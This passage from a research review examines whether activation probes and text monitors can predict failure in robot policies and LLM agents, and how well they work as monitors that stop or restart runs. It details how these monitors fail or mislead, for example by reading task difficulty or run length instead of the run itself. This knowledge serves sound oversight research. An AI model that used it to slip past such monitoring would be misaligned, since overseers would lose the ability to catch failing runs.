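None of these settings would work well for an overseer. The lowest alarm level interrupts nearly two thirds of the runs that would have succeeded. The highest catches only a third of failures in time to prevent them, and it leaves much less time to act on those.

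### In the policy or in the picture?

Rogers and colleagues read the activations at layer 0, averaged over the tokens that represent the camera image, where the language model has hardly begun to combine the image with the instruction. The probe may therefore be detecting something plainly visible, such as a gripper that has stopped beside a pot, rather than anything the policy computed about its chances of success. A classifier trained on the images alone would help settle this, but the study does not include one.

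The tasks' success rates also ranged from 12% to 80%, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising the task. The same problem affects the individual features. The researchers ranked features by the success rate of the 30 runs that activated each one most strongly. For three of the four features most associated with failure, all the top runs came from a single task, and each had only one success among its 30 top runs. The published examples of these three features all come from the moka-pot task, where only 12% of runs succeed, so about four successes in 30 would be expected anyway. The fourth feature, number 480, is more interesting because its top runs came from four tasks and 29 of the 30 failed. It was most active when the robot was close to the object it was supposed to pick up and had nearly stopped moving.

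*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. A logistic probe on layer 16 distinguished the 15 steps before each failure from earlier steps in the same failed runs with an AUROC of 0.972. A measure of how much the policy's actions changed under small image disturbances scored 0.496.

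This test is much easier than it looks because the steps before a failure always come late in the run, so a probe that could only tell late steps from early ones would score well. Mahato and Ren also trained and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without retraining the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.689. On undisturbed images, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, even though they had set the alarm level on those same runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since 43% of the undisturbed runs failed. Mahato and Ren say the result does not show that the activations add any information beyond the pixels, or that the policy uses the signal when it chooses actions.

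The best hint that the policy itself computes a failure-related signal comes from Yang and Mokalla's *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained two probes on the part of π0.5, a successor of π0, that produces movements. One probe read the direction of the robot's next movement and the other read the state of its gripper. They then used the probes' confidence to predict failure. Confidence about the direction was the strongest predictor, and confidence about the gripper was weaker. A control probe trained on random labels indicated that the real direction labels matter. One reading is that a failing policy has not settled on where to move. That would be more like the confidence signals in language models than like a judgment about the task.

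### Detectors that need no failures

Collecting failed runs is expensive and, with a real robot, can be dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for them by combining two signs that a policy is in an unfamiliar situation.

One sign is internal. They record the last-layer activations f on the data used to fine-tune the policy, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. During a run, they compute

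d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

a distance that counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training activations hardly varied. The policies they study start each chunk from random noise, which would also shift the activations, so the researchers always use the same noise when computing the distance.

The other sign is visible in the movements the policy plans. Each chunk extends beyond the movements that the robot carries out before the next chunk, so successive chunks overlap. Their overlapping predictions usually agree in a successful run, but in a failing run the policy often keeps changing its plan. The detector measures this disagreement, adjusts it for the robot's speed and averages it over time. It raises an alarm if either this score or the distance crosses its threshold.

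Seligmann and colleagues tested the method on six real-robot tasks with two policies, running each policy about 80 times per task. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a detector for catching failures while keeping most of its alarms correct. The external sign did better than the internal one in seven of the 12 task-policy combinations, worse in three and the same in two. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO tasks to test how well policies cope, the external sign averaged 0.96 and 0.75 for the two policies, compared with 0.87 and 0.64 for the internal sign.

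The combination scored 0.94 and 0.72 on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below the external sign alone. The internal sign still helps because it can raise an alarm while the movements look smooth, which led to clearly earlier detection for one of the two policies. It was also better on the real-robot task with drawers. The whole detector adds only 1% to 2% to the time the policy needs for each chunk.

However, a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen or fail in a familiar one, so detecting unfamiliarity is not the same as detecting failure. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures in which both the activations and the actions look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction. Overseers may most need a signal for these failures, because the robot's movements don't reveal them.

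### Predicting the type of failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, return to learning from failures, but train the probe only on steps recorded before each failure began. They suspected that activations recorded after a mistake teach a probe to recognise runs that have already failed, whereas an overseer wants to recognise runs that are about to fail. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the start of each failure in videos of the runs. The other labelling methods they tried gave worse early detection on LIBERO-X, their largest benchmark.

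To measure early detection, they plot the share of failures caught before they begin against the share of successful runs with false alarms, then average the curve's height up to a false-alarm rate of 40%. An alarm that went off at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 0.20. The recurrent version of *SAFE* was their strongest learned baseline.

| Test | New probe, familiar tasks | New probe, unseen tasks | *SAFE*, unseen tasks |
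|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T N1.7 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Real robot | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The new probe's lead is clearest with π0.5 and on new skills, which supports the idea of training on the steps before a failure. But both detectors perform much worse on unseen tasks, and on the real robot they barely beat random alarms.

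The probe also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. Podolinsky and colleagues report this as balanced accuracy, which gives every type equal weight, and compare the probe with a baseline that always names the most common type. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the probe's first guess was up to 79% better than the baseline. If all ten types occur in a test, the baseline scores 10%, so the probe scores only about 18% at best. The probe's three most likely types did up to 44% better than the baseline's three, so by the same reasoning they included the right type at most about 43% of the time. On the real robot, the probe's first guess was only 8% better than the baseline on unseen tasks.

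The method's most useful advance may be how it sets the alarm threshold. It looks for a threshold that limits false alarms to a rate α and catches at least a share β of failures before they begin. If the calibration data cannot support both limits, it returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments. When it did return one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for a standard conformal threshold. This comparison probably favours the new method, because it can leave out the hard cases, while the standard method always returns a threshold.

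With both limits, an overseer can also work out how far to trust an alarm. If a share π of runs fail, the probability that an alarm is right is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.5. If half of all runs fail, at least 71% of alarms are right. If only 5% fail, that minimum drops to 12%. A detector that works well on a benchmark where many runs fail could therefore give mostly false alarms on a robot that is already reliable.

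### Steering a robot towards success

All of this evidence comes from reading activations. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed activations and measured whether robots succeeded more often.

They recorded 15 runs of a task and collected activations from one layer of the part of the policy that produces movements. Instead of a single direction, they looked for all the directions in which activations vary a lot during successful runs but not during failed ones. They gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1 for each group of runs,

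weight = λ / (λ + c),

where λ is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. They then combined the success weight a with b, which is 1 minus the failure weight. When the two groups vary along the same directions, the combined weight is 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1). A direction with weights of 0.9 for success and 0.2 for failure gets 0.73, and one with 0.9 for both gets 0.10.

While the robot works, the method slightly shrinks the activations in directions with low combined weights, and this had large effects. At a strength of 0.1, a common choice, it multiplies the first direction by 0.97 and the second by 0.91.

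| Policy and benchmark | No steering | Single success-minus-failure direction | Contrastive steering | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 76% | – |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 62% | 71% | 84% | – |
| π0.5, RoboCasa (varied kitchens) | 40% | 42% | 55% | – |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% | 58% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 45% | – |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (26 tabletop tasks) | 58% | 68% | 80% | 55% |

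A variant that computed separate weights for each stage of producing a chunk reached 80% with π0.5 on LIBERO-10. On a real robot arm, steering raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials per task. Fine-tuning on the same 15 runs usually made the policies worse.

The random-direction control matters because it keeps the pattern of weights and changes only the directions they apply to. On average, random directions slightly hurt performance, so the gains depend on having the right directions. But results varied widely between tasks. On the ten MetaWorld tasks that Miao and colleagues list separately, random directions raised the average success rate from 36% to 61%, while contrastive steering raised it to 79%. More than half of the improvement on those tasks may have come from disturbing the policy in any direction, or from how the researchers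 chose the results. In this comparison, they reported the best of several steering settings for each task, while the unsteered policy had only one result.

The policies tested on LIBERO and MetaWorld also had unusual room to improve. Fully trained VLAs rarely fail on those benchmarks, so Miao and colleagues used versions from early in fine-tuning. GR00T and Diffusion Policy were fully trained and still gained 16 and 13 points on RoboCasa, so those results are better evidence in this respect.

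Failures on different tasks seem to have something in common. Weights computed for one task often helped on another, and they helped more when the failed runs of the two tasks varied in similar directions (correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa). Similarity between the successful runs made no measurable difference. Another experiment used only failed runs, from four tasks that π0-FAST had never completed in 16 attempts. Suppressing the failure directions produced some successes on three of the four, with rates of 38%, 12% and 6% at the best settings. These results fit the shared failure zone in *SAFE*, although the two studies used different methods.

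COAST is good evidence that differences between the activations of successful and failed runs affect what the robot does, but weaker evidence that a policy tracks its own success. The directions it steers along could encode movements that work, such as a steadier approach to a handle, and strengthening those would help even if the policy had no estimate of how the run was going. The method also subtracts each group's average before measuring variance, which removes the difference that a difference-in-means probe uses. Steering along that difference instead raised success by only 2 to 10 points. A more direct test would remove the direction that a failure probe uses and check whether the robot becomes less likely to retry a missed grasp.

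## Do these probes read the run, or only the difficulty of the task?

Early in a run, these probes seem to read mostly the difficulty of the task. Several probes applied at that stage score well on a mix of runs from many tasks, but fall close to chance when the comparison is limited to runs of the same task. A run-specific signal appears later, especially in weaker agents. An overseer could use a difficulty estimate to decide which tasks need attention, but not which of two attempts at the same task to trust.

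The robot results already gave one warning, since most of OpenVLA's failure features responded mainly to a single hard task.

### Two tasks and twenty runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the objection with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, without using any information from the run itself.

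The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 pairs the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair this is reversed, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The other 18 pairs each compare two runs of the same task, which have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.900. Within each task it is 0.500, because the predictor gives all ten runs the same score.

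The same split works for any detector:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross.

Here w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model. In the Django example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82 (about 0.988), which again gives 0.900.

As tasks are added, w shrinks quickly, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks while the number of all pairs grows with its square. With 500 equally hard tasks and the same number of runs for each, w would be about 1/500, or 0.2%. Real benchmarks also contain tasks that an agent always solves or always fails. These add many cross-task pairs but no same-task pairs, which lowers w further. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w was never above 0.07%. With w at 0.07%, going from chance to a perfect ranking on the same-task pairs would by itself raise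 the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003.

A_within is the average of the AUROCs for each task, weighted by the task's number of failure–success pairs. Tasks whose runs all succeeded or all failed have no such pairs and are excluded, so A_within describes only tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. These are also the tasks where watching the run could make a difference.

The study's largest corpus contains 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. A predictor given only the failure rate of the other attempts at a task scored 0.945 pooled across tasks. One given the text of the first five turns scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within task. The study also tested EarlyEval, a published monitor, on runs by a stronger model, where it scored up to 0.72 pooled before the agent had taken any steps.

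### Probing the agents' activations

Activations might contain information that a text monitor misses. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on Silva and colleagues' corpus, in which two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. They cut each run after one, three, five or ten turns, took the last token's activations from four layers, and trained linear probes to predict the final outcome on held-out tasks.

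The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for the number of tests, only one combination of layer and turn clearly beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen.

The controls suggest that the method could have found a signal. The probe scored 1.000 when given a feature that encoded the outcome, and stayed near chance when given random noise or shuffled labels. Probes also recovered the length of the run so far and the identity of the code repository almost perfectly. On Laguna, three simple measures of length beat the best activation probe in pooled AUROC at all four cut-offs, by 0.03 to 0.09, but scored only 0.50, or chance, among runs of the same task.

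The test was also large enough to exclude a strong effect. Laguna had 142 usable tasks with both outcomes, and the standard error was 0.0193. An effect is detectable 80% of the time if it is 2.80 standard errors from chance, which here means an AUROC of

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554.

So a true within-task AUROC of 0.60 is very unlikely, but 0.53 is quite possible.

This result doesn't show that the models have no estimate of how a run is going. The probes were trained on runs of many tasks mixed together, so they could improve their predictions by recognising difficulty. Turn ten is also early, since the median run on these tasks in this corpus lasted 39 steps for Qwen and 55 for Laguna. If two runs have the same chance of success at turn ten and their outcomes differ only because of later luck, no detector could tell at turn ten which one will succeed.

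Among 63,657 Llama runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the text predictor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. This comparison uses the same runs throughout because the easy runs would otherwise drop out as they finished. In the whole corpus, the within-task AUROC after 20 turns was 0.653.

The probes scored higher on weaker agents' runs. At ten turns, they scored 0.636 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 on the 405-billion-parameter one. In another corpus, with 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66). It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. That corpus has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or around 60 per model, so the individual scores are noisy. If the trend is real, these probes would be poorly suited to monitoring frontier agents.

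To test whether a probe reads the run, a comparison has to hold the model fixed as well as the task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven recent models that each attempted the same 500 issues once. Its text predictors scored about 0.61 when comparing different models' runs of one issue, but a score based only on which model was running reached 0.72. The predictors got 68% to 69% of pairs right when the weaker model had failed, but only 42% when the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded. They had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models from how those models worked.

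Shi and Assunção also show that much of the variation in outcomes is between runs of the same model on the same issue. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, these run-to-run differences accounted for 42% of the variation, and differences between issues accounted for 53%.

### The same confound in reasoning

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same issue in mathematics. Bulut took 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems and predicted whether each solution was right from the success of other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This predictor, which reads neither the problem nor the solution, scored 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes of reasoning models.

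Bulut then reconstructed a published result in which a probe had predicted success from the first few tokens of reasoning. In the data, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved each of 128 problems 256 times, with mixed success. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 on solutions pooled across problems. On the 22 problems with enough of both outcomes, it scored 0.496 when solutions were compared only within the same problem (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at every point tested up to token 512. The pooled score also fell, to about 0.55 by token 32. According to Bulut, activations just after the prompt still reflect the problem, and this information fades as the model writes. Similar fading might also help explain why Lugoloobi and colleagues got worse forecasts at high reasoning effort.

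A probe trained on mixed problems might simply overlook a run-specific signal. To look for one directly, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations from all its solutions, which removes anything that the solutions have in common, and trained a new probe on what remained. It scored 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 (0.522 to 0.588), and 0.52 to 0.54 after that. Probes fitted to single problems found most of the signal in three of the 22, with scores of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. Those three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. So there is an early signal, but it mostly identifies an unusual kind of failure. (*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses the same subtraction for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text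 instead of writing it word by word.)

The best evidence for a stronger signal comes from He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*. They sampled 32 attempts per question from four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary probes, reading activations 15% of the way through an attempt, lost most of their advantage over chance within questions. The researchers then trained probes on pairs of attempts at the same question, one successful (h₊) and one failed (h₋), taken at the same stage. The probe gives each activation vector a score s(h), and training minimises

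−log sigmoid(s(h₊) − s(h₋)).

Because s is a weighted sum, anything that adds the same amount to both scores, such as the question's difficulty, cancels out. At the last stage of reasoning, these probes' within-question results ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 across the 12 combinations of model and test.

Part of this success comes from reading the activations so late. A standard probe that read them just before the answer scored 0.48 to 0.92, and the new method beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations. By then the attempt may already contain the answer, so the probe could be checking a result instead of predicting one. He and colleagues did not test whether a reader of the text could do the same.

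| Detector | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, Llama 3 agents (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | before the start | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Text predictor, Llama 3 agents (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | turn 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Text predictor, Llama 3 agents (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | turn 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Activation probe, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Bulut) | token 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
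| Activation probes, average of four models (He and colleagues) | 15% of the way | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Activation probes trained on same-question pairs (He and colleagues) | last stage | – | 0.61 to 0.94 |

### When the length of a run gives the answer away

Comparing runs of the same task does not remove every shortcut. Many studies test a detector at a fraction of the run, such as 25% of the way through. At that point, a 40-turn run is on turn 10 and a 100-turn run is on turn 25, so a detector that can track the turn number can use it to determine the run's total length. Total length often predicts the outcome, but nobody knows it while the run is still going.

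Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on Automata, a published monitor that reduces a run to a sequence of abstract states. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn where it saw a similar number of turns. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so most of the monitor's apparent performance at the 25% mark probably came from leaked information about the run's length. The method from He and colleagues has a related limitation. It defines its stages by relative progress, so someone using it during a run would have to guess how much of the run remained.

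A detector can exploit run length even at a fixed turn if successful runs tend to end sooner, as they did in *SAFE*'s robot simulations. A run still going at turn 50 is then more likely to fail, whatever it contains. For coding agents, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared a text monitor with a control that only counts steps. With alarms set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens used by Qwen3.6-27B, and the step counter saved 11.4%. Counting steps alone therefore achieved more than half of the monitor's saving, but the monitor's additional saving suggests that the text contained useful information beyond the number of steps.

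Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, using a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning. On 73 held-out pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, but a simple text classifier did just as well. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time in the 185 pairs where the wrong answer came earlier in the text, and only 52% of the time in the other 52. The probe may mostly have been detecting that the model was about to answer too soon.

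### Finding the step that went wrong

If a detector follows the run, its estimate of success should fall when the run goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can locate that moment in failed mathematics attempts. They defined the faulty step much as Rogers and colleagues defined a robot's point of no return, using sampled continuations and the same 10% limit. Among attempts with such a step, its median position was 70% of the way through for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B.

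Faulty steps usually come late, so one can guess their position from the length of the attempt alone. For an attempt with L steps, the researchers guessed step f × (L − 1), rounded, with the fraction f fitted on other problems. They counted a guess as right if it was within two steps of the faulty one.

No single probe beat the length rule at finding the step where an attempt failed. For Qwen3-4B, one method picked the step at which the success estimate from a probe trained on final outcomes dropped most. It did worse than the rule in every training run. Even a probe trained on the faulty steps was right only 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did not beat it in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. The activations therefore seem to contain a little information about where an attempt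 failed, but not enough to be useful.

This result is tentative. The researchers estimated each faulty step from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so the labels are noisy. And in about half of the attempts, the activations recorded for the last step came from an earlier one.

What a probe learns also depends on its training target. Subhnil and colleagues compared failed attempts in which a faulty step had ruled out recovery with failed attempts that could still have recovered. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on final outcomes gave the unrecoverable attempt the higher success score in 76% of pairs. A second probe used the same activations but was trained on the share of continuations that succeeded, and it did so in only 40%. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the target may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the activations contained information about recoverability that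 the probe trained on final outcomes did not use.

### Is a reading of difficulty still useful?

An estimate of task difficulty can be very useful for deciding where to spend effort. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy chooses a task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. The tokens that run used are deducted from the budget, and its outcome is revealed. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible. With 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of Qwen's 500. A policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token, with initial estimates based on Laguna's record on the same tasks, solved 162. Using Qwen's true success rates would have raised the total to 173.

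Stopping runs early helped much less. On 250 of Laguna's tasks, a policy that took tasks in order and used Automata to stop bad runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than a policy that chose tasks by difficulty. With Automata added, the difficulty-based policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, which is not a clear difference.

In simulations with monitors of varying quality, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On the stronger model's runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. This is presumably because a policy with a small budget already avoids most of the tasks that fail, so there are few bad runs left to stop, and each false alarm ends a good one.

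These thresholds depend on the aim. The policies could skip hard tasks, and they had information on each task's average cost and, in most cases, how another model had done on it. An overseer who has to finish one particular task has none of these advantages and must choose between continuing and restarting. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates what run-level knowledge would be worth to that overseer. Restarting at points chosen by sampling continuations raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 0.07. When the researchers restarted 30 runs at the chosen points, eight times each, 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 26% expected from continuing. Run-level information is therefore valuable, but getting it here took many extra runs.

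### Do held-out tasks solve the problem?

Many studies test their probes on tasks that were not in the training data, so a probe can't score well by memorising particular tasks. But new tasks also differ in difficulty, and a probe can learn general signs of difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that used only properties of the task and scored 0.841 on held-out programming tasks. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports scores of 0.77 to 0.88 on held-out questions after 20% of the response, and about the same at a fixed 64 tokens, which rules out the leak from relative position. But the study has only three responses per question, mostly with the same outcome, so it can't separate the effect of the response from that of the question.

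Training on pairs of runs from the same task is a better answer. Wang and colleagues did this for part of their monitor's training, and also matched the two runs by progress, but they did not report a within-task AUROC. With a looser alarm that stopped up to 25% of good runs, restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Shi and Assunção point out that one would expect this result if the alarms mostly picked out hard tasks. Restarting with the interrupted run's edits available did better, at 71.8%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained a text predictor on same-task pairs, and its AUROC was only 0.547 after five turns.

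### Which findings survive?

The objection that probes read only task difficulty concerns prediction scores, so it doesn't apply to most of the experiments that changed activations. Switching off three attention heads stopped a model from recognising correct Countdown solutions, however difficult the puzzles were. The robot steering experiments in COAST compared successful and failed runs of the same task, so difficulty can't explain their gains either.

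Forecasts made before a model answers also remain valid if probes read only difficulty, because those forecasts are about the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used such forecasts to choose between models, which requires only a reading of difficulty. The late signal reported by He and colleagues held up among attempts at the same question, so it is the best evidence that a probe can compare two such attempts.

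Several of the most interesting results have not been checked in this way. Silva and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.83 for predicting the current program's test results, but that figure is pooled across tasks, and programs for easy tasks pass more often. They also found that probes could predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. A probe that recognised easy tasks could do this too, though it is less clear why its accuracy would fall for later edits. The near-chance results on the same corpus don't settle this, because they cover only predictions of the final outcome from the first ten turns.

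Zhang and colleagues' probes on intermediate answers may also be reading the difficulty of the problem. Bulut predicts that their scores would shrink substantially if answers were compared only with others to the same problem, but has not tested this. For robots, the closest thing to a test is *SAFE*'s experiment on a real arm. Failure rates were equal across tasks, so the probes could not predict failure from the task alone, and their scores were weak.

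The missing within-task score would sometimes take little work to compute. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes predict an agent's failure from its first round, with scores as high as 0.86 when tasks are pooled. The researchers have four to eight runs of every task, so they could check how well the probes separate successful from failed runs of the same task without running the agent again.

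## Can an internal success signal be used to check or stop a running agent?

An internal success signal can save a lot of computation by stopping runs that are likely to fail, at least with small models in simple text environments. Even a probe that measures only a task's difficulty can do this, because stopping a run that would fail saves tokens regardless of why it would fail. There is much less evidence that such a signal can catch the failures that matter most for safety, which are rare and which the agent does not disclose. AI companies run probes on live traffic, but the ones they have described detect misuse rather than whether a task succeeded.

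### The monitoring loop

At set points in a run, such as the end of each round of action and reply, a monitor of this kind takes the activations from one layer and uses a probe to turn them into a failure score. The agent continues unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case the monitor can stop the run, start a new attempt, pass the run to a stronger judge or call a person.

The loop needs activations, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the provider to run the loop. Even with open weights, live monitoring takes some engineering. Ruan and colleagues obtained activations by feeding finished runs back through the model. They note that vLLM, a program for serving language models, can now extract activations during a run, but it writes them to shared storage and requires one of its usual optimisations to be turned off.

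Running the probe takes almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate judge model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Extracting the activations also adds little delay. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), copying one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% to a batch of eight.

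A probe that uses little compute is not as good as a large judge, though. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested linear probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The probes did about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Gao also points out that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so a reader with all of that text and unlimited skill could do at least as well without them. A probe's advantage is that it extracts the information with little compute.

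### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Ruan and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a loop. They tested three open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent has to make an item by following recipes, and in WebShop, it has to buy a product that matches a request. They ran each model 800 times in each environment.

In Ruan and colleagues' method, a logistic probe reads the last token of the agent's action after each of the first six rounds, and a gate stops the run if the failure score is too high. A run that would have succeeded has to pass every gate. If two gates would each stop 2% of such runs, together they stop 2% if those are the same runs and 4% if they are all different. The method therefore caps the share of these runs that all the gates together may stop.

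They first set the share of would-be successful runs that each gate may stop, between 0% and 15%. They then use a set of calibration runs to choose a threshold that keeps each gate within its allowance with 95% confidence. Six possible allowances at each of six gates give 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They simulate each combination on separate validation runs, discard those that come within two percentage points of the cap, and keep the one that saves the most tokens. If no combination qualifies, the monitor doesn't stop any runs.

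| Environment and model | Tokens saved, 10% cap on lost successes | Best single gate, 10% cap | Tokens saved, 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

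In *Doomed from the Start*, the cascade did better than the best single gate everywhere, partly because the signal appears at different times, earlier on TextCraft than on WebShop. On TextCraft, AUROC after the first round was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59, reached 0.90 after round three and later exceeded 0.92, while Llama stayed near chance for the first two rounds. The rise on WebShop is harder to explain by task difficulty, because the task stays the same while AUROC improves, although the set of runs still going changes from round to round.

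The single gate may have been at a disadvantage. A gate calibrated on 50 successful runs can stop at most three of them (6%) if it is to lose no more than 15% of successes, the largest allowance, with 95% confidence. That would leave part of a 10% cap unused, while several gates together could use more of it.

Ruan and colleagues also replaced the probe with a monitor that used only simple features, such as token probabilities, text length and the number of error messages. With a 5% cap, this monitor saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, while the probe saved 41.6%. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the figures were 24.8% and 42.2%. These features contain very little information about the task, so the probe's lead could come partly from recognising hard tasks. A classifier that read the task and the agent's text would be a better comparison, and in several of the experiments described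 earlier, such classifiers performed almost as well as the probes.

If the probe does measure task difficulty, the successes lost under the cap would mostly be the rare ones on hard tasks. A monitor could lose nearly all of those and still keep 90% of successes overall.

The cap also held only on average. When Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the TextCraft data, as many as four exceeded it. For a firmer guarantee, they propose fixing the thresholds and testing them on new runs. If all n new successful runs pass every gate, one can be 95% confident that the true pass rate is at least

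0.05^(1/n).

With 114 successes the formula gives 0.974, and a guarantee of 0.99 needs 299 successes. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but eight attempts at the same recipe are not, so an overseer would need successes on many different tasks.

The cascade saves few tokens when the agent rarely succeeds. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs, and the cascade saved 2.4% of tokens with a 5% cap. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded more than twice as often, and the cascade saved 10.7%.

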